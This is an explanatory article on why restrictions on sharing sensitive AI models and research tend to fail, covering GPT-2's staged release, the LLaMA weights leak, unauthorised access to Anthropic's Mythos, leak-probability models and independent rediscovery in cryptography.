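# How access restrictions on sensitive AI research weaken over time

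## What restricted circulation is and what it is meant to achieve

Restricted circulation means sharing a model, finding or paper only with approved people or organisations. It lies between open publication, long the norm among artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and complete secrecy, where only the people who did the work see it. AI developers use it for models that could help with fraud or hacking, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its Mythos model. Security researchers use it for software flaws, and biologists and their journals use it for experiments that could guide an attacker.

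The custodian is the body that holds the restricted item and decides who may use it. The authorised group is everyone who has access under the restriction, including contractors and suppliers, who are easily overlooked.

### What a custodian restricts

The custodian of a model can restrict either who holds its weights or who uses it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it on their own machines indefinitely. A custodian can offer hosted access to let people use a model without giving them a copy. The model runs on the custodian's computers, and users send it requests. The custodian can switch off hosted access later, but it cannot disable copies that people have downloaded. Some developers also run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the developer blocks for the public.

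A finding, such as a flaw in a web browser or a test result showing that a model can help with a dangerous task, can be small enough for a person to remember and repeat outside the building. Some findings also stop being dangerous quickly. Once the browser's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix, knowing about it is of little use to an attacker. Coordinated disclosure relies on this. The finder tells the software maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a fixed period.

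How dangerous a method or paper is depends on whether the reader has the skill and equipment to follow it. Biologists call research "dual-use" when its results can serve both protection and attack. Whoever controls such research can publish the conclusion and withhold the steps, as a US advisory board at first proposed for two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

Forms of restricted circulation overlap in practice. If a lab withholds a model's weights but publishes the method for producing them, others can still reproduce the model, and the restriction lasts about as long as it takes someone to do so.

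### From the decision to the end

A restriction begins when a custodian decides that open publication is too risky for now and limits access to an authorised group, which at first may be only its own staff. The group then tends to grow, because the custodian needs outsiders to test for misuse, build defences and run the computers. Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on its language model GPT-2, noted that more partners mean a higher chance of a leak. The research can leak even through the people best able to study its dangers.

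Restricted circulation ends in one of four ways. First, someone in the authorised group may leak the item or have it stolen. Second, outsiders may build the same thing themselves. Third, outsiders may work out the withheld part from what the custodian has published. Fourth, the custodian may release the item, sometimes because a release condition (a test, date or event it stated in advance) has been met.

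A custodian can also plan from the start to lift its restrictions through a staged release, in which it publishes weaker versions or admits small groups before the full release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described the gaps between stages as time for work that lowers risk, such as watching for malicious use and studying potential harms. The gaps have no standard length, and substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Such plans are easily disrupted. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

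### Why the aim is usually time

Few people who withhold AI research expect to keep it secret permanently. When OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding GPT-2, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the implications of such systems. These aims were modest and realistic, since most of the techniques behind any new AI result are already published.

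The custodian hopes to gain preparation time, which is the period between the first restricted use of a capability and its availability to people outside the authorised group. The restriction only delays the harm unless defenders use that period to fix software, build detectors, measure how bad the misuse would be or write rules.

Whether withholding research makes anyone safer depends on whether attackers or defenders would have gained more from its publication. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out the factors that decide this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). One is what each side would have known without publication. If attackers would soon discover the same thing independently, withholding it mostly keeps defenders ignorant. Another is how well each side can absorb and apply what it reads. The remaining factors concern defenders: whether publication brings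 in more people to look for a remedy, whether an effective remedy exists, and how hard it is to get the remedy to everyone who needs it.

By these measures, disclosing software flaws often favours defence. The maker can usually write a patch and send it to many machines in an update, and attackers may well find the flaw even if it isn't disclosed. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that people debating openness in AI had imported their concepts and conclusions from computer security, where these conditions are common. AI researchers cannot assume that disclosing their own work will also favour defence. For example, a program that writes plausible lies exploits its readers, whose vulnerability can't be fixed with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe's verdict on AI was tentative, and they urged the field to draw on a wider set of neighbouring disciplines before settling its own policy.

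A temporary restriction can help least in the cases where the reasons to withhold research are strongest. If a remedy exists, a head start of a few months is valuable because defenders can finish applying it before publication. Publication does the most damage when there is no remedy, but delaying it then also achieves the least, unless something else changes in the meantime.

### A simple model of how long a restriction lasts

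Suppose that leaks occur at a constant rate of *a* per year, outside rebuilding at a rate of *b*, and authorised release at a rate of *c*, each independently of the others. Recovery from published parts can go into *b*, since outsiders do the work in both cases. In a short interval d*t*, a restriction that is still in force has a chance of (*a* + *b* + *c*)d*t* of ending. The probability *S* that it survives to time *t* therefore shrinks in proportion to itself, and the solution is

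*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*a* + *b* + *c*)*t*)

with a mean life of 1/(*a* + *b* + *c*) years.

In an invented example with no planned release, *c* = 0. The leak rate *a* is 0.3 per year, or roughly one leak every three years, and the rebuilding rate *b* is 2 per year, so outsiders would take six months on average to rebuild the work. The mean life of the restriction is then 1/2.3 of a year, or 5.2 months, and the chance that it survives a full year is 10%. If the custodian stopped every leak, the mean life would rise to 6 months. Halving the rebuilding rate instead, with the leak rate unchanged, would raise it to 9.2 months. When the rates are this unequal, the largest one mostly determines how long the restriction lasts, and reducing the others adds little time.

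Real rates are not constant, most clearly because rebuilding takes a minimum time. If rebuilding in the example is impossible for the first three months and proceeds at *b* = 2 after that, the mean life is 7.7 months, and stopping all leaks raises it to 9. Security is then worth somewhat more than the constant-rate version suggests, because a leak is the only way the work can get out during those three months. Over time, the rebuilding rate *b* usually rises as computing gets cheaper and related papers appear, while the leak rate *a* rises with the size of the authorised group.

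The rates are also linked. A public announcement that something is too dangerous to share can attract people who want to rebuild it. A successful copy weakens the custodian's reason to keep the original restricted, so an increase in *b* also raises *c*. Both happened with GPT-2.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The San Francisco research lab OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word of a text, on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages. It could continue a few opening lines for several coherent paragraphs, though a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). In May it named this approach "staged release".

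| 2019 | Version published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper and code for generating text; kept the dataset and training code |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes; began sharing the two larger models with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a report and a model-sharing agreement that others could reuse |
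| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full weights and a detector for the model's text |

(OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later restated them.)

OpenAI said it was worried about malicious use, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing at scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It thought the field would eventually need norms for publishing risky work and wanted to start that discussion early.

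*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. In it, a senior member of OpenAI recalled people saying in 2018 that the lab should not release the model before that November's midterm elections. The same person said that withholding was partly symbolic, a way to do "something different to the default" while the stakes were still low. OpenAI also wanted to frame the subject before rivals did. In January 2019 Google researchers had published a post about a related design and mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting application.

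The restriction worked only if other capable groups also withheld large models, and for a while most did. Hugging Face, a developer of language software, decided not to release the large model. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size copy.

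Some teams restricted access more loosely than others. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model built specifically to write fake news, along with models for detecting its output. The team had built Grover in about two months. They did not post the largest generator online, but they published the training code, and researchers could get the weights by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers. Zellers told Shevlane that his vetting consisted of searching for the person's name on Google.

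Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full GPT-2 model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent around 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros. Google had provided the computing, the expensive part, for free. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need", and that the mystique around the model had made copying it more attractive. An hour's call with OpenAI staff did not change his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, persuaded him not to publish. Shlegeris thought the direct harm from GPT-2 would be small, but argued that researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's caution before something truly dangerous came along.

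Leahy kept the model private, but it was a poor copy. The forum discussion *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) recorded that it was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published, and one commenter called his restraint purely symbolic. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019), Leahy admitted to beginner's mistakes in his testing and maintained that the model's strength was beside the point. The episode is encouraging but thin evidence that persuasion can maintain a restriction, since it involved one student changing his mind about a file that would have had little effect.

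In August, *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) released the weights of a working copy of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built by two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's published code, and their model scored close to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. Google again supplied the computing, which the students valued at about $50,000. Although Google had no part in the restriction, it had removed the main barrier to copying the model, which was cost. Shevlane pointed to a commercial motive, since people who build on code written for Google's chips will tend to go on renting them. The students had emailed GPT-2's authors with technical questions but got no reply, so OpenAI missed its chance to talk with them as it had with Leahy.

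In September Salesforce published CTRL, a model that was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer, and the Grover team released its biggest generator, citing the other models already available. Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. He estimated that about 4 to 7 months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2. The preparation time is longer if counted from OpenAI's first internal use in 2018, but outsiders could not have used those earlier months to prepare because they did not know about the model.

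Several groups studied GPT-2 during those months. Researchers at Cornell University asked readers to rate the credibility of its text out of 10, and the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that the model could be tuned to write propaganda for four ideologies. Groups at the Universities of Oregon and Texas studied the model's biases and how well software could detect its text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI said was not enough to rely on alone.

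OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model without waiting for a working defence. In *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019), it explained that the largest model was barely more convincing than the one already public, and that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other groups had also released larger models by then. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to provide a test case of a complete staged release, although the senior member Shevlane interviewed admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. The lack of observed misuse could equally mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

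Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth using again. They recommended that the field develop frameworks for weighing the trade-offs of publication, distribute risk analysis across many organisations, and set up channels for labs to discuss unreleased work with each other. OpenAI had found such discussions difficult because its staff often did not know whom to contact at another lab and the talks touched on proprietary systems.

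Many machine-learning researchers were scornful from the first week. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported in *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat* (2019). Others complained that they could not fully check the results without the model. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare when MIT Technology Review covered the August release. Shevlane's explanation for the suspicion does not depend on OpenAI's motives. A powerful new capability both earns scientific credit and creates risk, so a lab that warns of the risk will sound as if it is claiming the credit.

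Other critics doubted that GPT-2 was special enough to withhold. On one standard test of word prediction, it improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.5, where lower is better. That is a fair point about word prediction, but the concern was about long coherent passages, which the test does not measure. Probably the most serious objection came from Zellers, who argued that defenders need the strongest model to build detectors and that refusing it to researchers was "the biggest danger". OpenAI's partnerships with four institutions only partly addressed this objection.

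Commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* drew a reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai set out a case for release but declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model. His title borrows "zero-day", the computer security term for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe warned about this kind of borrowing later that year. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's attempt to restrict release, even those who thought GPT-2 was not especially risky.

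Looking back on the decision in 2024, Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, compared himself to a trader who is right about where a market is going but gets the timing wrong (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, anyone with a rented eight-chip server could train the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

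## Leaks from the authorised group

No leak from OpenAI's four partner institutions became known before outsiders replicated GPT-2, but four institutions is a small group. Meta gave many more people access to its LLaMA models in 2023, and the weights were on a public message board within a week. In 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it.

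### Why the risk grows with the group

It takes only one person to leak. Suppose that everyone in the group has the same small chance *p* per year of leaking, by accident or on purpose, and that they act independently. A group of *N* people then produces *Np* leaks per year on average, and the chance of at least one leak by time *t* is

1 − exp(−*Npt*)

At an invented rate of one leak per 1,000 person-years, a group of 1,000 people would produce an average of 0.5 leaks in six months, which gives a 39% chance of at least one. Expanding the group to 4,000 people would raise the average to two leaks and the chance to 86%, and would shorten the mean wait for the first leak from a year to three months.

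Each new organisation also brings computers, accounts and suppliers, which an intruder can break into without an insider's help. If the 1,000 people work at 50 organisations, and each organisation has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes the item, the total leak rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per year, and the chance of a leak within six months rises from 39% to 53%. A custodian knows how many organisations it has approved, but it may have little idea how many people and machines can access the item through them.

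### Grimes's model of secret-keeping

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* from real secrets comes from the study of conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. His formula for the chance *L* of exposure by year *t* is

*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

The term (1 − *p*)ᴺ is the chance that none of the *N* people leaks in a given year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one does. Grimes used that chance as the average number of leaks per year.

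He estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
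| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, which favours the conspirators. Even so, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

The invented rate in the earlier example is about four times Grimes's highest estimate and more than 200 times his lowest, the PRISM figure. For a group of 4,000 people, the chance of a leak within six months would be 0.8% at his lowest rate and 39% at his highest. A custodian who took the PRISM figure at face value would conclude that leaks were hardly worth worrying about.

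An AI model is probably more likely to leak than a secret surveillance programme. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of a "defectible" conspiracy, one whose members lose little and gain a lot by defecting. An NSA employee who reveals a surveillance programme risks prison, while a researcher who passes on the weights of a language model might only lose access to the next one, and would win the admiration of many people online. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) also points out that a confession often fails to turn a conspiracy theory into an accepted fact because outsiders can't tell whether to believe it, whereas anyone who downloads leaked weights can check that they are real by running them.

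A flaw in Grimes's formula makes it understate the risk of leaks from large groups. The term in square brackets is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, which limits the formula to an average of one leak per year however many people know. At one leak per 1,000 person-years, the formula gives a 27% chance of a leak within six months for 1,000 people, compared with 39% using the plain rate *Np*. For 4,000 people, it gives 39% compared with 86%. The two methods agree when *Np* is small. For the moon-landing hoax, the plain rate would cut the 3.7 years to 1.8, so the flaw makes Grimes's case look weaker than it is.

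Readers found a different error within days. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as their members die, and his graphs showed the probability that the secret had already come out going down over time. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients springing back to life. Grimes had put a changing leak rate into an equation that holds only for a constant one. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published that March, added up the risk over time instead:

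*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁽ˢ⁾] d*s*)

where *N*(*s*) is the size of the group at time *s*. His main results assumed groups of constant size, so they stood.

Authorised groups usually grow, so the corrected form is more useful. With the plain rate, the integral is *p* times the number of person-years the group has accumulated. A group that grows steadily from 1,000 to 4,000 people over six months accumulates 1,250 person-years. At the invented rate, its chance of a leak is 71%. Admitting someone at the start adds half a person-year to the total, while admitting them in the last week adds very little.

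Grimes later applied the corrected equation to a growing group in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). He estimated that a hoax confined to about 53,000 public health staff would take 171 weeks to reach a 50% chance of exposure. Adding the researchers publishing on the disease, whose number rose quickly, cut the estimate to 50 weeks.

The estimates of *p* have drawn more lasting criticism than the equations. Hagen mainly objected that Grimes sampled only conspiracies that had failed. Nobody can count the ones that are still secret, and leaving them out makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Hagen also objected that Grimes had counted whole workforces when far fewer people knew, which has the opposite effect. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a rate 100 times higher.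 Nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thought three cases were far too few and the resulting rate was implausibly low. The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, which supports the objection to the sample size. Grimes himself described his figures as conservative approximations and expected *p* to vary widely between secrets.

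Another objection, which Hagen attributes to the philosopher M Dentith, is that none of the three whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Edward Snowden, for example, was a contractor who came across the NSA's programmes and objected to them. Hagen replied that all three nonetheless worked inside the institutions concerned. For a custodian, this means that the people able to leak include some who never asked for access and never agreed with the restriction.

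The shape of the curve survives all this. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argued that this kind of reasoning cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. At the invented rate, a group of ten would have a 0.5% chance of leaking in six months. Grimes reached much the same conclusion, and thought secrets survive mainly when few people know them.

### When any holder can release the item

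Grimes's model treats leaks as accidents or betrayals that happen at random. People may also leak because they believe the public would be better off, and this risk also grows with the number of people who have access. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses a group in which everybody wants what is best for the world and any member can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The action happens as soon as the most optimistic member decides to take it. The more members there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is badly wrong.

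In their model, releasing the item has a true value *V*, which is negative if release would do more harm than good. Each of *N* holders estimates *V* with an independent random error and releases the item if the estimate comes out above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. A single holder wrongly favours a harmful release with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the probability that at least one of them does is

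1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose none of the holders is selfish or biased, but their errors in judging the value of release follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of release is −1, a holder has to be wrong by at least a full standard deviation to favour it. One holder makes that mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder makes it is 50% with four holders, 82% with ten and 97% with 20.

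Real holders tend to make the same errors because they read the same evidence and talk to one another, which weakens the effect. A custodian can also choose people who accept the restriction and threaten to punish anyone who breaks it. On the other hand, the model leaves out fame, money and grudges as motives for leaking.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one member can block an action. If a paper needs the consent of all ten reviewers, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group will withhold too much. Bostrom and his co-authors gave the UN Security Council veto as an example.

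The first of three proposed remedies is for holders to pool their evidence and debate it. Connor Leahy did this in 2019 when he talked to others before deciding to keep his copy of GPT-2 private. This doesn't always work, because people can still disagree after sharing everything, and sometimes they disagree about whether to share the evidence at all.

The second remedy doesn't require holders to communicate. The winner of an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the prize by most, so sensible bidders lower their bids. A holder who is tempted to release something can likewise ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In the paper's example, both the errors and the true values across many possible releases follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone holder should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two holders should wait for an estimate above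 0.54, and each of four for one above 1. Few people can calculate this threshold for a real decision, because they know neither the number of other holders nor the spread of their errors, but they can still require a higher estimate when there are more holders.

The third is to let the group decide and go along with the result, even if one disagrees. The group can defer to a law or an existing institution, or hold a vote. If the five holders in the earlier example each act alone, there is a 58% chance that one of them makes the harmful release. If they follow a majority vote, the chance is 3%. Holders who cannot contact the others can imagine how the group would vote and follow the result they expect. American microbiologists took a similar collective approach on a large scale in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they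 could agree on safety rules at the Asilomar conference the following February.

Bostrom and colleagues took seriously the objection that, under their principle, Daniel Ellsberg should apparently not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, because most people with his clearance would have voted against it. They replied that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than those who did damage. They also suggested that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have backed Ellsberg. They argued that the curse could be real even if lone action has done more good than harm so far, and that it may have offset excessive deference to authority.

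Having outsiders vote on a release suits Ellsberg's case but fits restricted research poorly, because outsiders can't judge an item they haven't seen. A vote also can't stop someone who ignores the result. Only limiting the number of people able to release the item reduces that risk, and that number depends heavily on whether the custodian hands out copies.

### LLaMA, February to July 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running them but restricted access to the weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society organisations and industry laboratories could apply through an online form, and Meta granted access case by case for non-commercial use. Successful applicants downloaded the weights to their own machines. Meta later counted more than 100,000 requests for access.

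On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the LLaMA weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which each downloader also passes pieces of the file to others. On the same day, somebody proposed adding the link to Meta's public page for the LLaMA code. Copies were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 4 March.

The leaked files reportedly contained an identifier that pointed to one approved applicant. Marking each copy can help a custodian find out who leaked it and might deter someone who knows about the mark, but it doesn't help get the file back.

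Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness and kept sharing the models with researchers. It also asked Hugging Face to remove copies and GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove a program that downloaded the weights. Both sites complied, but the torrent had no owner who could take it down. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that let people with the leaked file run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop instead of a specialised computer.

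In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. On 18 July Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use as well as research, under a licence that required only the very largest companies to ask for separate permission. The restriction on the first version had held for seven days, and Meta gave up on restricting the series less than five months later. The leak did not necessarily cause the change of policy, since Meta had commercial reasons to want its models widely used.

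### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more tightly and gave the weights to nobody outside the company. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it offered hosted access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations, a group that later grew. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws in testing and written working attacks. The partners were to use it to fix their own systems first.

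Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since launch day. They belonged to a chat group that hunts for information about unreleased models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), Bloomberg had learned that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The earlier leak made this one easier, whereas leaks in the simple model are independent.

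Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning a supplier's computer systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that supplier.

The launch-day date, the contractor's role and the method all come from Bloomberg's reporting. Its source was one unnamed person, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos in April, but much weaker evidence for the source's claim that the group had avoided cybersecurity work. Bloomberg also reported that the group had accessed other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Verge's account in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized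 Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access as of 23 April.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He reckoned that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. Grimes reasoned the same way, but the argument doesn't quite fit the reported facts. The unauthorised users got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, and the reports don't trace the access to any of the partners, so halving the number of partners would not have closed that route.

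Lindner went further and said that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies did not have access. Defenders can reasonably plan as if these agencies had access, but nobody produced evidence that they did. The incident showed that enthusiasts with one helpful contact could get in, and intelligence agencies have more contacts.

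Both restrictions failed much sooner than a constant leak rate would suggest. At one leak per 1,000 person-years, a group of 4,000 would have a 7% chance of leaking in its first week and a 1% chance on its first day. The true rates may have been higher. The risk also seems likely to be greatest at the start, when a famous new model attracts people who collect such models and the custodian is still setting up accounts. Two well-known failures can't settle the matter, since they have the same bias as Grimes's sample, in that reporters didn't cover restrictions that held for months without a leak.

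The two leaks had different consequences because the outsiders obtained different things. Meta could not disable the downloaded copies of LLaMA. The Mythos group could reportedly only send requests to computers that Anthropic or its supplier controlled, so closing that route would end the group's access. Whoever controls the computers may also have records of the intruders' requests, which a developer cannot have when outsiders run a downloaded model on their own machines.

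However, intruders can't be cut off until someone notices them. If Bloomberg's dates are right, the Mythos group had been using the model for two weeks when the story appeared. Intruders also keep some of what they gained after losing access. For example, they can still exploit a software flaw they found with the model's help, unless the software's maker has fixed it.

### Resold access

People with legitimate access to a hosted model can also resell that access. Programs usually reach such a model through an application programming interface (API), which identifies the paying customer by an account. A reseller passes other people's requests through an account, so hundreds of users may appear to the developer as one customer.

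The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said the cost of attacks had fallen largely because hacking software was widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The software had spread beyond its intended users, as its makers had designed it for security teams to test their own defences.

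The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. Its warning is therefore evidence of a working market in resold access, but not that any withheld model had reached it. Still, a reseller with an account in a trusted access programme would have something much more valuable to sell.

A person who leaks weights only has to do it once for everyone to have them, but someone who resells access has to keep an account open and loses customers whenever the developer closes it. The developer can therefore repeatedly reduce the number of unauthorised users, but each reseller it misses may serve many buyers, and a reseller whose account is closed can try to open another. Buyers can also switch to cheap open models, which the NCSC named alongside the resellers and which no developer can cut off by closing an account.

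## Outsiders rebuild the restricted work

Attackers can get a restricted capability without a leak if another company builds it and releases it openly. The open models that the NCSC named alongside the resellers came from companies that had built their own. A custodian can't prevent this by guarding its own copy, however well it does so.

### How several groups reach the same result

Researchers in a field read the same papers and buy the same equipment, so when one group reaches a result, others are often close to it. In the simple model of how long a restriction lasts, the rebuilding rate *b* is the sum of the rates of all the groups trying to rebuild the work. If one group would take two years on average, five such groups working independently would produce the first copy after an average of 4.8 months. In practice, groups are often waiting for the same advance, such as a faster chip or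 a new training method, and several may finish soon after it arrives.

News that a project has worked also leads other groups to try it when they otherwise wouldn't have. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and earn $40 million if it succeeded, and a lab puts the chance of success at 20%. The expected return is $8 million, less than the cost, so the lab declines. Then a rival announces that it has succeeded. If the lab now puts its own chance at 80%, the expected return is $32 million and the project is worth funding. The rival has revealed only that the project is possible, but it can't warn the public or recruit partners widely without revealing that.

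A custodian can keep outsiders from rebuilding restricted work by hiding that the result exists. British and American organisations did this with two discoveries in cryptography and stayed ahead for years. Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced its protein model AlphaFold 3, and others rebuilt it in about four months.

### Public-key cryptography, differential cryptanalysis and AlphaFold 3

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they could do without one, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973 that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Early the next year Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key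 over an open line. GCHQ classified all three results.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea, and a method equivalent to Williamson's, in November 1976, nearly seven years after Ellis and less than three after Williamson. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. None of them knew about the work at GCHQ, which the agency acknowledged only in December 1997. They were working on the same problem, because delivering secret keys to many users was as awkward for civilian computer networks as for armies. GCHQ seems to have gained little from its head start, because the computers of the early 1970s were too slow to make the methods attractive.

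Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of public view for much longer. In 1974, the IBM team designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) realised that an attacker could encrypt many pairs of slightly different messages, compare how the outputs differed, and work out the key. The team strengthened DES against this attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the attack and their design reasons secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 and found DES surprisingly resistant to it. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known. He explained that publication would have exposed a powerful technique that worked against many ciphers, and would have weakened the American lead in the field.

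Outsiders took sixteen years to make the discovery, a long time given that it needed no special equipment. Few people outside government studied code-breaking in the 1970s, and nobody had told them there was anything to find. The secrecy also left other defenders unaware of the attack. In 1987, engineers at the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL that turned out to be vulnerable to it, more than a decade after IBM had guarded against it.

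AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but withheld the code and weights. Scientists could use it only through a website that limited daily predictions and the molecules they could include. The restriction appears to have had more to do with Isomorphic's drug-discovery business than with safety. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code to academics within six months.

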